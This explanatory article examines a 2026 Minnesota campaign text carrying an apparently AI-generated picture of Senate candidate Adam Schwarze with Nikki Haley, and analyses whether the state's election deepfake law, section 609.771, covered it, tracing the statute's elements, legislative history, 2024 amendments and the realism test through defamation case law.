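# The AI Image of Adam Schwarze and Minnesota's Election Deepfake Law

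## What was the text message about Adam Schwarze?

In April 2026, a campaign text message in Minnesota drew public attention because of its picture. The message attacked Adam Schwarze, a Republican candidate for the U.S. Senate, and the picture appeared to show him with Nikki Haley, a former U.S. ambassador to the United Nations. The picture was apparently made with artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, Minnesota has had a criminal law against using deepfakes to influence elections. A deepfake is a realistic fabricated image, video or sound recording of a real person. The message raised the question of whether the election law covered it.

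Almost everything public about the episode comes from one short item by a Twin Cities television station, FOX 9's *AI campaign text sparks deepfake law questions in Minnesota* (2026), published on April 16. A former state senator and a city council member from Lakeville, a suburb south of Minneapolis, had voiced concern about the message on social media. FOX 9 noted that the Republican convention was coming in May, which matters because the law applies only at certain times in a campaign. The station then spoke to "a couple of legislators" who had worked to pass the law, and they agreed that the ban did not cover this message. They thought the picture looked like a cartoonish caricature, and the statute covers only an item "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows real speech or conduct.

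FOX 9 did not identify the sender or name the critics or legislators. It also did not give the message's wording, the date it was sent or the number of recipients. The station called the picture AI-generated but did not name a tool or explain how anyone had established this. Its report includes no comment from Schwarze or Haley. No other news organization appears to have covered the story, and the critics' original posts do not seem to have resurfaced.

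The most serious gap is the sender's identity, since a prosecutor would need to know who sent the message and what that person knew about the picture. The picture is almost as hard to characterize. The word "cartoonish" comes from a reporter's paraphrase of what the legislators thought, and their opinion, though informed, would not bind a court.

Some of the confusion comes from the loose use of the word "deepfake" in politics. Altimari and McIntire (2026), in *At the Races*, a CQ Roll Call campaign newsletter, applied it to three advertisements from the 2026 season. One showed Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, waving to a parade crowd with bulging biceps. Another showed Peggy Flanagan, a Minnesota Democrat running for the same Senate seat as Schwarze, standing on a pile of cash with her hand out. The third showed James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, wearing a dress and singing a parody of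 "My Favorite Things". All three used the politician's real likeness, though few viewers would likely take the pile of cash for news footage. The Schwarze picture was plainly a deepfake in this loose sense. Whether it was one in the narrower sense that matters under Minnesota law depends on how real it looked.

### Why a picture with Haley could hurt

Schwarze was a newcomer to politics with a long military record. In FOX 9's *GOP-endorsed Adam Schwarze makes his pitch to voters in Minnesota Senate race*, he said he joined the Marines on his 18th birthday and spent ten years as an infantryman, with combat deployments to Iraq and time at U.S. embassies. He said he then returned to the University of Minnesota, became an officer in 2012 and served his last 11 years in the Navy SEALs. He was running for the Senate seat of Tina Smith, a Democrat who was retiring.

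His main rival was Michele Tafoya, a former sports broadcaster whom many Minnesotans knew from NFL telecasts. She raised $2.04 million in the first three months of 2026, compared with his $280,000, according to Alpha News (2026), a Minnesota news site. The campaign arm of the Senate Republicans backed her, and her campaign was promoting a poll that put her 30 points ahead among primary voters. Chen (2026) reported in the Minnesota Reformer article *Former Navy SEAL wins GOP endorsement in crowded race for Senate* that Schwarze courted the party's most committed Trump supporters and presented himself as "uncompromising" next to the more moderate Tafoya.

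Haley was an awkward person for a candidate with that pitch to stand beside. She had run against Trump in the 2024 presidential primaries and stayed in the race despite her defeats. Alpha News' *Nikki Haley makes pitch to Minnesota Republicans ahead of Super Tuesday* covered her appeal for votes in a Bloomington hotel ballroom that February, two days after she lost her home state of South Carolina by just over 20 points. Trump had already made support for her a test of loyalty, vowing in January to bar her donors from the "MAGA camp", meaning his Make America Great Again movement. Diaz (2024), in *Billionaire investor ridicules Trump warning against donating to Nikki Haley’s campaign*, reported that one donor, the hedge fund billionaire Clifford Asness, ridiculed the threat and said he might now give more. Defying Trump was riskier for a Republican who needed the votes of Minnesota activists.

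Haley did come to support Trump later in 2024, and so did some of her Minnesota backers. One former state representative told MPR News that she had "pretty much followed Nikki Haley's lead" (*In bid for party unity, former Republican state rep swaps support*, 2024). So the quarrel was, at least nominally, over well before Schwarze's campaign.

Another Minnesota Republican's actions suggest that an association with Haley was still a political liability. Kristin Robbins, a state representative, had supported Haley openly, and in a February 2024 interview she said of her voters that she was "not going to hide from them". About a year later, while she was considering a run for Smith's seat, several of her pro-Haley posts disappeared from X. Eberwein (2025), in *Potential Minnesota GOP Senate candidate deleted pro-Nikki Haley posts*, found that the deleted posts included some celebrating Haley's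 campaign announcement and her win in Washington, D.C., and one criticizing a pro-Trump resolution at the Republican National Committee. Robbins' office did not answer when Eberwein asked for the reason, so her motive is an inference, though an easy one to make. Robbins did not break with Haley for good. She ran for governor instead, and Haley signed a fundraising letter for her.

Chen reported that Schwarze had once donated to Haley's presidential campaign and that Tafoya had criticized him for it. The sender may have chosen a picture of Schwarze with Haley to remind Republicans of that donation, but this is a guess because the wording of the message is not public. FOX 9 did not say whether Schwarze and Haley had ever posed for a real photograph. Nothing published links Tafoya or her campaign to the message, and she was one of several rivals who stood to gain from it.

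Tafoya's loyalty to Trump was also in question, because her past criticism of him resurfaced as she prepared to enter the race. In the Washington Examiner article *Michele Tafoya’s past Trump criticism resurfaces as Minnesota Senate race takes shape*, a Republican strategist said such criticism is "never ideal in a Republican primary". Both leading candidates therefore had reason to worry about how Trump's supporters saw them.

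### How Minnesota parties choose nominees

In April, the opinions that mattered most were those of a small group of party delegates. Minnesota's parties begin their endorsement process in February with neighborhood meetings called precinct caucuses and finish it in late spring at a state convention, where delegates vote on whom to endorse. Republicans require 60 percent of the vote, and the delegates keep voting until a candidate reaches it or they give up. More than 2,000 delegates took part in 2026, according to the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Minnesota GOP Convention Holds Moment of Silence for Derek Chauvin* (2026), and the contest for governor took ten ballots.

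An endorsement gives a candidate the party's official backing but not a place on the November ballot. Voters choose the nominee in an August primary, and a candidate who loses at the convention or skips it may still run in the primary. Some candidates promise to respect the delegates' choice, some refuse, and some promise but later change their minds. In 2024, Republican delegates endorsed Royce White, a former professional basketball player, for the Senate. MPR News (2024) reported that Joe Fraser filed for the primary despite having said he would honor the endorsement.

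The endorsement's value varies from year to year. A Minnesota Star Tribune story from the spring of 2026, which ran in the Miami Herald as *Michele Tafoya courts wary GOP activists in Minnesota Senate run* (2026), observed that the state's primary voters tend to follow the endorsement. It gave the example of Tim Pawlenty, a well-known, well-funded former governor who skipped the endorsement process in 2018 and lost the primary. White won both the delegates' endorsement and the nomination, but lost the general election to Senator Amy Klobuchar by nearly 16 points.

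The same story said the delegates lived mostly in rural and exurban areas and were closer to Trump's movement than the average Republican voter, and that many of them loathed the party establishment. A picture with Haley could matter a good deal to them, even if it might mean little to a suburban voter in August. Schwarze also had more at stake at the convention than Tafoya, because he had pledged to drop out if he did not win the endorsement. Tafoya had made no such promise and said she wanted a broader electorate to weigh in, so losing the endorsement would only have complicated her campaign.

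FOX 9 published its item about six weeks before the Senate endorsement vote, when delegates could already be seriously comparing candidates and there was still time to repeat an attack. Text messages suit an electorate this small, since a couple of thousand phone numbers would cover every delegate in the state. It is unknown whether the message about Schwarze went to delegates, a wider list of Republicans or some other group.

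### How the race ended

On May 29, Republican delegates in Duluth took up the Senate race, which began with six candidates. Schwarze led the first ballot with just under 39 percent. He won on the sixth with 62 percent, according to MPR News' *Schwarze wins GOP endorsement in U.S. Senate race* (2026). Lakeland News' *Adam Schwarze Wins Minnesota GOP Endorsement for U.S. Senate* (2026) reported 62.6 percent for Schwarze and 31.8 percent for Tafoya. In a written statement that CBS News quoted, Schwarze dedicated the endorsement to the activists who turned out for the February caucuses and "refused to let Washington D.C. pick our candidate".

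Tafoya filed for the primary the following Monday. The contest was similar in the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), the Minnesota branch of the Democratic Party. Its delegates favored Lieutenant Governor Flanagan, and her main opponent, U.S. Representative Angie Craig, had given up on the convention days earlier to compete in the primary.

On August 11 Democratic voters backed their delegates' choice, Flanagan, who beat Craig by about 20 points, but Republican voters rejected Schwarze. Tafoya won the Republican nomination, as CBS News (2026) projected that night, with 52 percent of the vote to 24 percent for Schwarze and 11 percent for White. About 407,000 people voted in the Republican primary, roughly 200 for every delegate who had been in Duluth. Trump had stayed out of it, according to the Associated Press story that 23ABC (2026) carried. The Republican nomination for governor also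 went to someone other than the convention's candidate, Kendall Qualls. Axios reported in *GOP finds its next progressive target in Minnesota* that Lisa Demuth, the speaker of the state House, won it.

Just before the polls closed, Schwarze told MPR News that he would not support Tafoya if she won (*Schwarze says he won’t back Tafoya for U.S. senator*). He complained that he had no place in a debate at Farmfest, an annual farm show, and that national Republicans had worked against him. He said that if he lost, it would be because "we couldn't compete against the D.C. Goliath". He did not mention the text message.

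Trump endorsed Tafoya for the general election, although she had once urged him not to run for president (CBS News, *Trump endorses Michele Tafoya, who once urged him not to run*, 2026). His endorsement was not enough in a state where Republicans had not won a statewide contest for two decades. Flanagan defeated Tafoya on November 3 and kept the seat for the Democrats. CBS News (2026) projected her win that night. The result was 54 percent to 44.

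## What does Minnesota's election deepfake law prohibit?

The law at issue is section 609.771 of the Minnesota Statutes. The current wording, in the Minnesota Legislature's *609.771 Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, fills less than two pages. The crime has six elements, and a conviction requires all of them:

- The item is a "deep fake", as the statute spells the word.
- The accused disseminated it or agreed to disseminate it.
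- The accused knew it was a deepfake or acted with reckless disregard, which means going ahead despite awareness of a serious risk that it was one.
- The depicted individual did not consent. This is the person whom the deepfake shows saying or doing something he or she did not say or do.
- The accused meant to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.
- The dissemination took place in the covered period, meaning the times before conventions and elections when the law applies.

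A message that lacks one of these elements does not violate section 609.771, however misleading it may be.

### What counts as a deepfake

The definition covers video, film, sound recordings, electronic images and photographs, along with any "technological representation of speech or conduct" substantially derived from one of them. The picture in the Schwarze text message is an electronic image, so its format is covered. The realism test, which requires that a reasonable person would take the item for real, is harder to meet. The legislators who spoke to FOX 9 thought the picture failed it.

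A deepfake must also depend substantially on "technical means" and not on another person's skill at impersonation, which excludes a comedian's imitation of a candidate's voice. Ordinary photo editing can meet this requirement because the definition never mentions artificial intelligence. Cutting Haley out of one photograph and pasting her beside Schwarze in another would involve technical means, as would using an image generator.

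Official and press descriptions often make the law sound narrower than it is. The Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) describes deepfakes as the product of "tools powered by artificial intelligence", and the Star Tribune defined them similarly in its coverage of the 2024 changes. But a prosecutor would not have to prove that the Schwarze picture came from AI. On that point, evidence that somebody had fabricated it by technical means would be enough.

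The depicted individual does not have to be a candidate. Haley was not running for anything in Minnesota, but she and Schwarze could both be depicted individuals if the picture showed them doing something they never did. The statute's definition of "candidate", which matters for the intent element, includes people seeking federal office, so the law protects Senate candidates.

### Spreading it, and the sender's state of mind

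This section makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake or enter into "a contract or other agreement" to do so. That could cover both a campaign that hires a texting company and the company itself, if each had the required state of mind. The section does not prohibit making a deepfake, so a designer who produced the Schwarze picture and kept it on a laptop would not have violated it.

Section 609.771 does not define "disseminate". The same 2023 act, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*, also created a separate crime for sexual deepfakes. For that crime, it defines dissemination as publication, or distribution to one or more people other than the depicted individual. A court might borrow that definition, and then a single text message would be enough. The statute sets no minimum audience, although the Secretary of State's guide refers to anyone who "widely shares" a deepfake.

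The guide also treats an agreement to share a deepfake as a violation, even if nobody has shared it yet. That is a natural reading of the law's words about contracts, but the elements of consent, intent and timing all describe the dissemination. It is unclear how a prosecutor would prove when a message "takes place" if it was never sent.

The statute has two requirements about the sender's state of mind. First, the sender must know that the item is a deepfake or recklessly disregard the possibility that it is. A volunteer who forwards a fabricated picture believing it is real commits no crime, unless the volunteer saw a serious risk that it was fake and sent it anyway. Second, the sender must intend either to injure a candidate or to influence the result of an election. A flattering fake could therefore qualify too, such as a recording, invented by a campaign, of a popular governor praising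 its candidate.

The first of these purposes fits the Schwarze message better. If the sender was trying to sway convention delegates, a defense lawyer could argue that an endorsement vote is not an election. The lawyer would have a hard time arguing that an attack on Schwarze was not meant to injure him.

Minnesota's election deepfake law, section 609.771, is stricter about consent than its sexual deepfake law. A person who spreads a sexual deepfake is guilty only if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person shown had not consented. Section 609.771 has no such condition, so the lack of consent appears to be enough, regardless of what the person spreading the deepfake knew about it. The section also has no rule for an image of two people when only one has consented. Schwarze, however, is very unlikely to have consented to an image attacking him.

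Finally, the law applies only during the 90 days before a "political party nominating convention" or after absentee voting begins for a primary or general election.

### What the law leaves out

The law has no express exception for parody, satire, or material labeled as made with AI. But an obvious joke or a prominent label may keep a reasonable person from believing that the scene is real, in which case the item is not a deepfake under the law.

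Other parts of the same bill include exceptions. One part lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue, but it protects people who spread such a deepfake on a matter of public interest if they clearly identify it as a deepfake, act in good faith to prevent its further spread and serve a lawful public purpose. It also protects some scientific and educational uses. The criminal section on sexual deepfakes has similar exemptions and shields internet services and phone companies from liability for what other people post or send.

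None of this applies to the election crime. The act gives internet providers immunity only in connection with the sexual crime, but the Minnesota House of Representatives summary of the new law mentions the immunity directly after describing the election crime, which could lead a reader to think it applies to both.

Legislators added the election section's only exemption in 2024. It covers a broadcaster or cable system that carries a deepfake produced by a candidate when federal law requires the station to carry it. Federal law generally forbids stations to censor candidates' advertisements, so without the exemption a station could have faced prosecution in Minnesota for obeying federal law. The exemption does not cover newspapers, websites, senders of text messages or advertisements from outside groups. A journalist who shows a deepfake to expose it would have to rely on the intent element,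 since reporting on a fake is different from trying to injure a candidate with it.

### Penalties

In most cases the maximum sentence is 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine or both. The maximum rises to 364 days and $3,000 if the offender intended to cause violence or bodily harm. The highest maximum, five years and $10,000, applies only to someone who breaks the law again within five years of a conviction under the same section. *Act Summary Chapter 58* (Johnson and Davis, 2023), a guide from the legislature's nonpartisan research staff, classes the three levels as a misdemeanor, a gross misdemeanor and a felony.

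News coverage has tended to give only the maximum penalty. *Minnesota lawmakers pass bill to criminalize people who share political and sexual deepfakes* (Ahmed, 2023), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, reported that prosecutors could seek up to five years in prison for disseminating deepfakes, but did not mention that this required a previous conviction. A first offender who shared something like the Schwarze picture without intending violence would face the lowest penalty level.

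When a court convicts a candidate for state or local office under the deepfake law, it must declare the nomination or office forfeited, in addition to any fine or jail sentence. Section 211B.17 of the state's campaign law, reproduced in the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Statutes 2024* (2024), sets out the procedure. It also applies when somebody else commits the offense with the candidate's "knowledge, consent, or connivance". A judge may waive forfeiture if the offense was trivial or an honest mistake and forfeiture would be unjust. But that exception refers to trials under the campaign chapter, and section 609.771 is in the criminal code. A court might have to decide whether the exception covers a candidate convicted over a deepfake.

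Forfeiture does not apply to a candidate for the U.S. Senate, because section 609.771 limits it to "state or local office". Someone could argue that section 211B.17 alone covers a Senate candidate, because it refers simply to "a candidate" and the campaign chapter's definition of that word includes people running for Congress. The argument looks weak, since the legislature wrote the narrower wording specifically for deepfake convictions.

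Another reason for the limit is that the U.S. Constitution sets the qualifications for senators and makes the Senate the judge of its own members' elections, so a state judge has little power to take a seat away. Minnesota's ballot rules make a similar distinction. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) require election officials to keep certain people off the ballot, including anyone with a felony conviction whose civil rights the state has not restored. This rule does not apply to races for president, vice president, U.S. senator or U.S. representative.

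A Senate candidate convicted over a deepfake could thus go to jail and still keep the party's nomination. The candidate might, however, be barred from appointment to certain offices. Section 609.771 applies that bar to a convicted state or local candidate "or other individual," and that phrase seems broad enough to include someone who had run for the Senate.

### How the law was made

Representative Zack Stephenson (DFL-Coon Rapids) introduced House File 1370 in February 2023, and Senator Erin Maye Quade (DFL-Apple Valley) carried the Senate version. The bill covered both sexual and political deepfakes, and Stephenson borrowed from laws in California and Texas. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Can deep fakes be regulated?* describes a committee hearing where he warned that the technology made it easier to produce "convincing fake news or propaganda," which could affect the outcome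 of elections.

Stephenson's first version of the bill applied only in the 60 days before an election, like California's law. Paul Torkelson, a Republican, wondered whether that was long enough, since well-funded opponents often try to define a candidate early with negative advertising. Stephenson answered that the bill restricted speech and so had to be narrow. He said a deepfake just before an election was especially dangerous because the victim had no time to discover and rebut it. The period had grown to 90 days by the time the House voted.

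The March 30 floor debate on HF1370, which would make it a crime to share some deepfakes, covered still images like the one later circulated about Schwarze. According to Saadeh in *MN House Passes HF1370, a bill that would make it a crime*, Republican Anne Neu Brindley supported the bill but worried about still pictures. She offered an amendment on "electronic images or photographs produced using photo editing software", arguing that they had "a lot more gray area" than video or sound. She pointed out that the definition depends on speech or conduct, and that it can be hard to tell what conduct a photograph shows. Her colleague Harry Niska agreed, saying that campaigns needed bright lines and that he feared people would use lawsuits and prosecutions as election tools.

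Stephenson replied that the standard was clear and that a fabricated image could do harm "without any opportunity for redress". The amendment failed, so still images stayed under the same rule as video. Neu Brindley's concern looks well founded given the Schwarze dispute, because a picture of two politicians side by side contains no speech, and a prosecutor would have to explain what false conduct it showed.

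Even so, the House passed the bill 127–0. Stephenson had opened the debate by reading a speech that ChatGPT wrote for him, to show how far the technology had come. Maye Quade did the same in the Senate, where the bill passed 64–1 on May 10. Faircloth (2023), in *Bill regulating 'deepfake' technology passes Minnesota Senate*, noted that Eric Lucero, a Republican cybersecurity professional, had co-sponsored it. The one opponent, Republican Nathan Wesenberg, told the Senate he wanted a higher civil penalty. He must have meant the part on sexual deepfakes, because the election part had no civil penalty.

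This agreement then briefly broke down, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *MN HF1370* (2023). Negotiators from the two chambers had added a long set of rules for online services that children use, as shown in their May 11 report, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1370* (2023). The House passed the enlarged bill by only 71–57 the next day. Walter Hudson, a Republican who had praised the original bill and signed on as an author, then removed his name.

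On May 15 the House reversed itself and sent the bill back to the negotiators, who dropped the rules on children's services. The bill then passed 131–0 in the House and 66–1 in the Senate, which suggests that the earlier close vote had nothing to do with deepfakes. Governor Tim Walz signed the bill on May 26, and it took effect on August 1, 2023.

Viewers could mistake the fakes circulating at the time for the real thing. Ahmed described an altered video from that January in which President Joe Biden, who had been talking about tanks, appeared to attack transgender people. It drew hundreds of thousands of views, although it may not have fooled most viewers. Stephenson likewise spoke to the House about "highly realistic yet completely false depictions". The harm he and his colleagues described did not include cartoonish pictures, which gives some support to the legislators' reading of the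 law in April 2026.

### What changed in 2024

Stephenson and Maye Quade returned to the subject within a year. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a fake Biden voice told them to save their votes for November. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Lawmaker says ‘aggressive’ action needed to combat use of AI, deepfakes* (2024) reports that Stephenson cited the calls as proof that "deepfakes are here". Secretary of State Steve Simon said he knew of no similar call in Minnesota but that officials could not assume it wouldn't happen there.

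The first drafts would have changed the law more than the final version did. *S.F. No. 3550* (Stangl, 2024), an analysis by Senate staff, describes a new definition of a deepfake that would have covered an item that gave a reasonable person a "fundamentally and materially different understanding" from the one they would get from the unaltered original. That test suits a doctored recording, but it would be awkward to apply to a picture generated from scratch, which has no original to compare it with. The draft would also have exempted websites, newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services whose only role was to distribute political advertisements.

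This time Republicans objected. Torkelson tried to remove the forfeiture penalty, saying that taking people off the ballot went beyond what members intended when they voted for the 2023 law. Stephenson replied that the state should treat candidates harshly if they knowingly use illegal means to win. KSTP's *Lawmakers already looking to strengthen new deepfake law* reported that in the Senate, Republican Andrew Mathews told colleagues the bill moved "a lot closer to First Amendment issues". He also pointed out that Minnesota had not yet held an election under the original law.

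The changes finally passed as part of a much larger elections bill, House File 4772, which *CH 112* (Erickson and Stangl, 2024) summarizes. An amendment that the Minnesota House of Representatives (2024) prepared for the negotiators on May 9 contains the final wording on recklessness, timing and broadcasters. The final bill left out the new definition and the wide media exemption.

The table compares the Minnesota Legislature's *609.771 Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023) before and after the Legislature amended it in *Chapter 112--H.F.No. 4772* (2024).

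| Provision | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a deepfake | Realism test plus technical means | Same |
| Sender's awareness that the item is a deepfake | Knows or "reasonably should know" | Knows or acts with reckless disregard |
| Period before a party convention | None | 90 days |
| Period before an election | 90 days | From the start of absentee voting |
| Broadcasters and cable systems | No exemption | Exempt when federal law requires them to carry a candidate's deepfake |
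| Jail terms and fines | Three levels | Same |
| Convicted state or local candidate | No loss of office | Forfeits the nomination or office |
| Civil court orders | Injunction, an order to stop | Injunction or other equitable relief |

The change in the required state of mind made convictions harder. Under the 2023 wording, a jury could convict a sender who never suspected a fake if a reasonable person in their position would have. Under the newer standard, reckless disregard, the sender must have been aware of a serious risk that the material was fake. Carelessness about where the picture came from would no longer be enough to convict the sender of the Schwarze message.

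The new timing rules both widened and narrowed the law. Legislators added the convention period in 2024, though news reports sometimes attribute it to the 2023 law. The original statute referred only to the 90 days before "an election". The message about Schwarze would probably have come too early under that wording, because it was circulating by mid-April, almost four months before the primary.

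The changes took effect on different dates. Forfeiture applied to crimes committed on or after July 1, 2024. The act gives no date for the provision on recklessness and timing, but *Minnesota Bill Addressing Deep Fakes Passed Before Adjournment* (2024), a notice from State and Federal Communications, a firm that tracks campaign rules, gives August 1. The Secretary of State's 2024 guide describes the older version, including the "should have known" standard, so it is out of date on both the timing and the required state of mind.

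### Has the legislature changed it since?

The 2024 version of section 609.771 was in force when the Schwarze message went out. The Minnesota Legislature's 2025 edition has the same text as the year before, and its history line ends with the 2024 act. The official list of amendments showed nothing newer at the end of April 2026, about two weeks after FOX 9's report.

Legislators did take up deepfakes again that spring, but to target "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. *new minnesota law targets harmful ai deepfakes*, from the student news site RubicOnline, describes the bill, House File 1606. The House passed it 132–1 on April 23, a week after the story about the campaign text. It is less clear whether any member introduced an unsuccessful bill to amend the election section in 2025 or 2026.

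## Was the image realistic enough to break the law?

If the picture of Schwarze and Haley looked the way the legislators described it, it probably wasn't realistic enough to break the law. But no prosecutor has publicly taken a position on the message and no court has considered it, so the question is still open.

Under section 609.771 of Minnesota law, an item is a deepfake only if it is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts speech or ..." by someone who "did not in fact engage in" it. A jury would have to decide how lifelike the picture is, what a reasonable person would believe it shows, and whether the speech or conduct never happened.

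The words "so realistic that" mean the belief must come from the picture's realism. If a text message contained a stick figure and the words "Schwarze met Haley last week", some recipients might believe the claim, but not because of the stick figure. A flawless image also falls outside the definition if no sensible viewer would think the scene took place.

Brown (2024), in *Minnesota 'Acting as a Ministry of Truth' With Anti-Deep Fake Law*, read the test more broadly, arguing that even an absurd AI picture of a candidate could be criminal because the law requires only that a reasonable person "might possibly be fooled by it". The statute's wording is "would believe", which is much harder to prove. Lawyers challenging the law in federal court made a narrower complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*, that terms such as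 "realistic" and "reasonable person" are "vague and subjective". That objection is harder to dismiss, because two jurors could honestly disagree about whether the same picture looks real, and section 609.771 gives them no way to measure realism.

### How much the legislators' opinion counts

In FOX 9's paraphrase, the legislators who spoke to the station called the picture a caricature, which could mean two things. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a parody case, the U.S. Supreme Court used a dictionary definition of caricature as deliberate distortion that exaggerates a person's features for satirical effect. But people also call a picture cartoonish when it has the waxy skin and flat lighting of a low-quality image generator, even if the faces have the right proportions. An exaggerated drawing falls far below the law's threshold for realism, while a waxy but well-proportioned picture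 might be close to it.

A Minnesota court would give the legislators' opinion little or no weight in deciding what the statute means. The state's Court of Appeals set out the rule in a 1986 insurance case, *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co., Matter of*. Legislators' remarks in committee or debate during a session are admissible to show what they intended, but their testimony after the session is not.

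The same court returned to the issue a year later, in a dispute between the Minneapolis police chief and the city's civil service commission over the status of police inspectors under a 1961 law. The commission had heard a former state senator testify about what the legislature meant by the law, but he was on the city council in 1961 and did not enter the Senate until 1963. Judge Nierengarten's opinion in *Bouza v. Gallagher* (1987) said the court was "reluctant to consider this testimony". Unlike the former senator, the legislators FOX 9 interviewed had worked on the law in question, but they were speaking to a reporter almost three years after it passed.

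Courts are wary of such statements because a law reflects the understanding of many legislators, most of whom never explain their votes. Justice Simonett made this point for the Minnesota Supreme Court in *Handle With Care v. Dept. of Human Serv* (1987), a dispute over day care rules. A footnote repeated a judge's joke that people who cite legislative history pick out the parts that favor them. The court still consulted recordings of the legislature's debates, giving "some weight" to what a bill's sponsor had said about its purpose and treating other remarks with caution.

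A court can consider even those recordings only when a statute's wording is unclear. Judges "cannot simply go to the legislature and ask" what a law means, according to *Judicial Interpretation of Statutes*, a guide from the Minnesota House's research staff (Johnson, 2020). If the words are clear, the court enforces them, even when there is evidence that legislators wanted something else. Otherwise, state law lists what a judge may consider, including "the mischief to be remedied" and "the contemporaneous legislative history" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2023).

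The 2023 debates would therefore matter more than the 2026 interview. Stephenson's emphasis on highly realistic fakes would help the sender of a cartoonish picture, but the House's rejection of Neu Brindley's amendment on still images would help a prosecutor whose case depended entirely on a still image. If the law's meaning were still hopelessly unclear, the sender could rely on the rule of lenity, which protects people from punishment under unclear criminal laws. Johnson describes it as a last resort.

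Much of this may be irrelevant, because the legislators were mostly giving an opinion about how one picture looked, and jurors can judge that for themselves. The legislators also saw the picture while a reporter was asking them whether it was an illegal deepfake, whereas most people who receive a campaign text glance at it without any such warning.

A later dispute suggests how much an accusation of fakery can change the way people watch an ad. A super PAC supporting Angie Craig ran an attack ad against Peggy Flanagan that critics called a deepfake. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate.) Political analyst Blois Olson had already seen the ad when he came across the accusation, and he "had to go back and rewatch it", he said in FOX 9's *New era of AI in political ads raises concerns over deepfakes*. By the time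 of the interview, he had watched it 15 to 20 times and concluded that most of it was a very traditional attack ad. The statute does not specify how long a reasonable person would look, but 20 viewings seems like too many for that test.

### What a reasonable viewer takes as fact

Defamation law is the closest guide, because courts hearing defamation cases have long had to decide whether a reasonable reader would take something as a statement of fact. *Falwell* is the best-known example. In 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a fake liquor advertisement with a photograph of the evangelist Jerry Falwell and an invented interview about a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine copied the layout of a real Campari campaign and added small print at the bottom telling readers not to take the ad seriously.

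The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the ad as describing actual events, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award, holding that a public figure cannot recover for distress over such a publication without proving that it contained a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Court also praised political cartoons, including those that made Lincoln's gangling posture and Franklin Roosevelt's cigarette holder memorable.

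The fake ad looked convincing, but its content showed it was a joke. The same reasoning applies to the Minnesota test. Brown cites a picture from the satire site the Babylon Bee in which Governor Walz waves so hard that his forearms fly off. No reasonable person would believe this happened, however much the picture looks like a photograph, so Brown's fear that the law covers absurd images seems overstated.

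In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court considered a satirical news story that some readers had believed. The story, published by a Dallas newspaper, described local officials jailing a six-year-old for a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. The court ruled for the newspaper because the test was how a reasonable reader, a person of ordinary intelligence who reads the whole piece with some care, would understand it. The confusion of actual readers did not settle the matter. If Minnesota courts took a similar approach, testimony from a few recipients who believed the Schwarze picture was real would be useful but would not decide the case.

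The Dallas story, however, grew sillier as it went on, giving an attentive reader many chances to catch the joke, while a single picture of two politicians offers hardly any. Under the realism test, a plausible scene is therefore more dangerous than an absurd one. The Daily Signal described a 2026 advertisement praising U.S. Representative Josh Gottheimer that included both kinds of scene, generated with AI. In one, he beat Donald Trump in a boxing ring. In another, he stood in front of the Capitol with Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, and the narrator said he had worked for both. Viewers are unlikely to mistake the fight for news footage, but a real photograph of the three men together could easily exist.

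A mailer in another 2026 House race attacked Rebecca Bennett, a New Jersey Democrat, with a likely doctored picture of her standing among officers. In News From The States' *Campaign mailer in House race spawns accusations of AI manipulation*, Ben Dworkin, director of a public policy institute at Rowan University, said the question was how far a campaign may go with "imagery that never really happened".

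The Schwarze picture showed a plausible scene. He and Haley were both Republicans, he had given money to her campaign, and candidates often pose with better-known politicians. A recipient could therefore have suspected a fake only from the way the picture looked.

Whether an image seems absurd also depends on what the viewer already knows. The federal trial judge who first heard the challenge to the law wrote that it does not penalize "pure parody or satire". A 2025 post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-"Deepfakes" Law*, responded that sometimes the joke is the absurdity of that particular person saying those words, so a viewer has to know the person to get it. A devoted Schwarze supporter might have laughed at an image of him beside Haley, while a delegate who knew only about the donation would have had little reason to doubt it.

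Defamation requires a false statement that damages a person's reputation, and a substantially true statement is not defamatory. Section 609.771 has neither rule. A picture of Schwarze with Haley might convey something roughly true about his past sympathies, which could defeat a defamation claim. Under the deepfake law, that rough accuracy would not matter if the conduct in the picture never occurred.

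### Small screens, captions and labels

People usually read text messages on a phone, where the small screen hides many of the flaws that give a fake away. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared a collage of six pictures of Trump with Anthony Fauci, the federal health official whom many conservatives blamed for pandemic restrictions. Three were real, and the three that showed the men embracing were apparently AI fakes. Michigan Public (2023) listed the signs: blurred hair, unnatural arms and hands, and nonsense lettering on a backdrop that was supposed to be the White House briefing room. A viewer could easily miss all of these in a picture a couple of inches wide.

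Section 609.771 has no rule about size or viewing conditions. The natural reading is that a jury should judge the image as people received it, not enlarged on a courtroom screen. A defense lawyer could reply that anyone can zoom in on a phone. Size matters only for pictures that are already close to photographic, because thick outlines and an oversized head are obvious even in a thumbnail.

The material around a picture can make it more believable. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, called the mixing of real and fake pictures in the Fauci collage "particularly sneaky", because the real ones seemed to lend the others credibility. A record of Schwarze's donation printed beside the Haley picture might have worked the same way, but a court might not count this against the sender. Defamation courts generally read a publication as a whole, whereas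 Minnesota's definition of a deepfake depends on how realistic the "item" is, and a true caption does not make a picture more lifelike.

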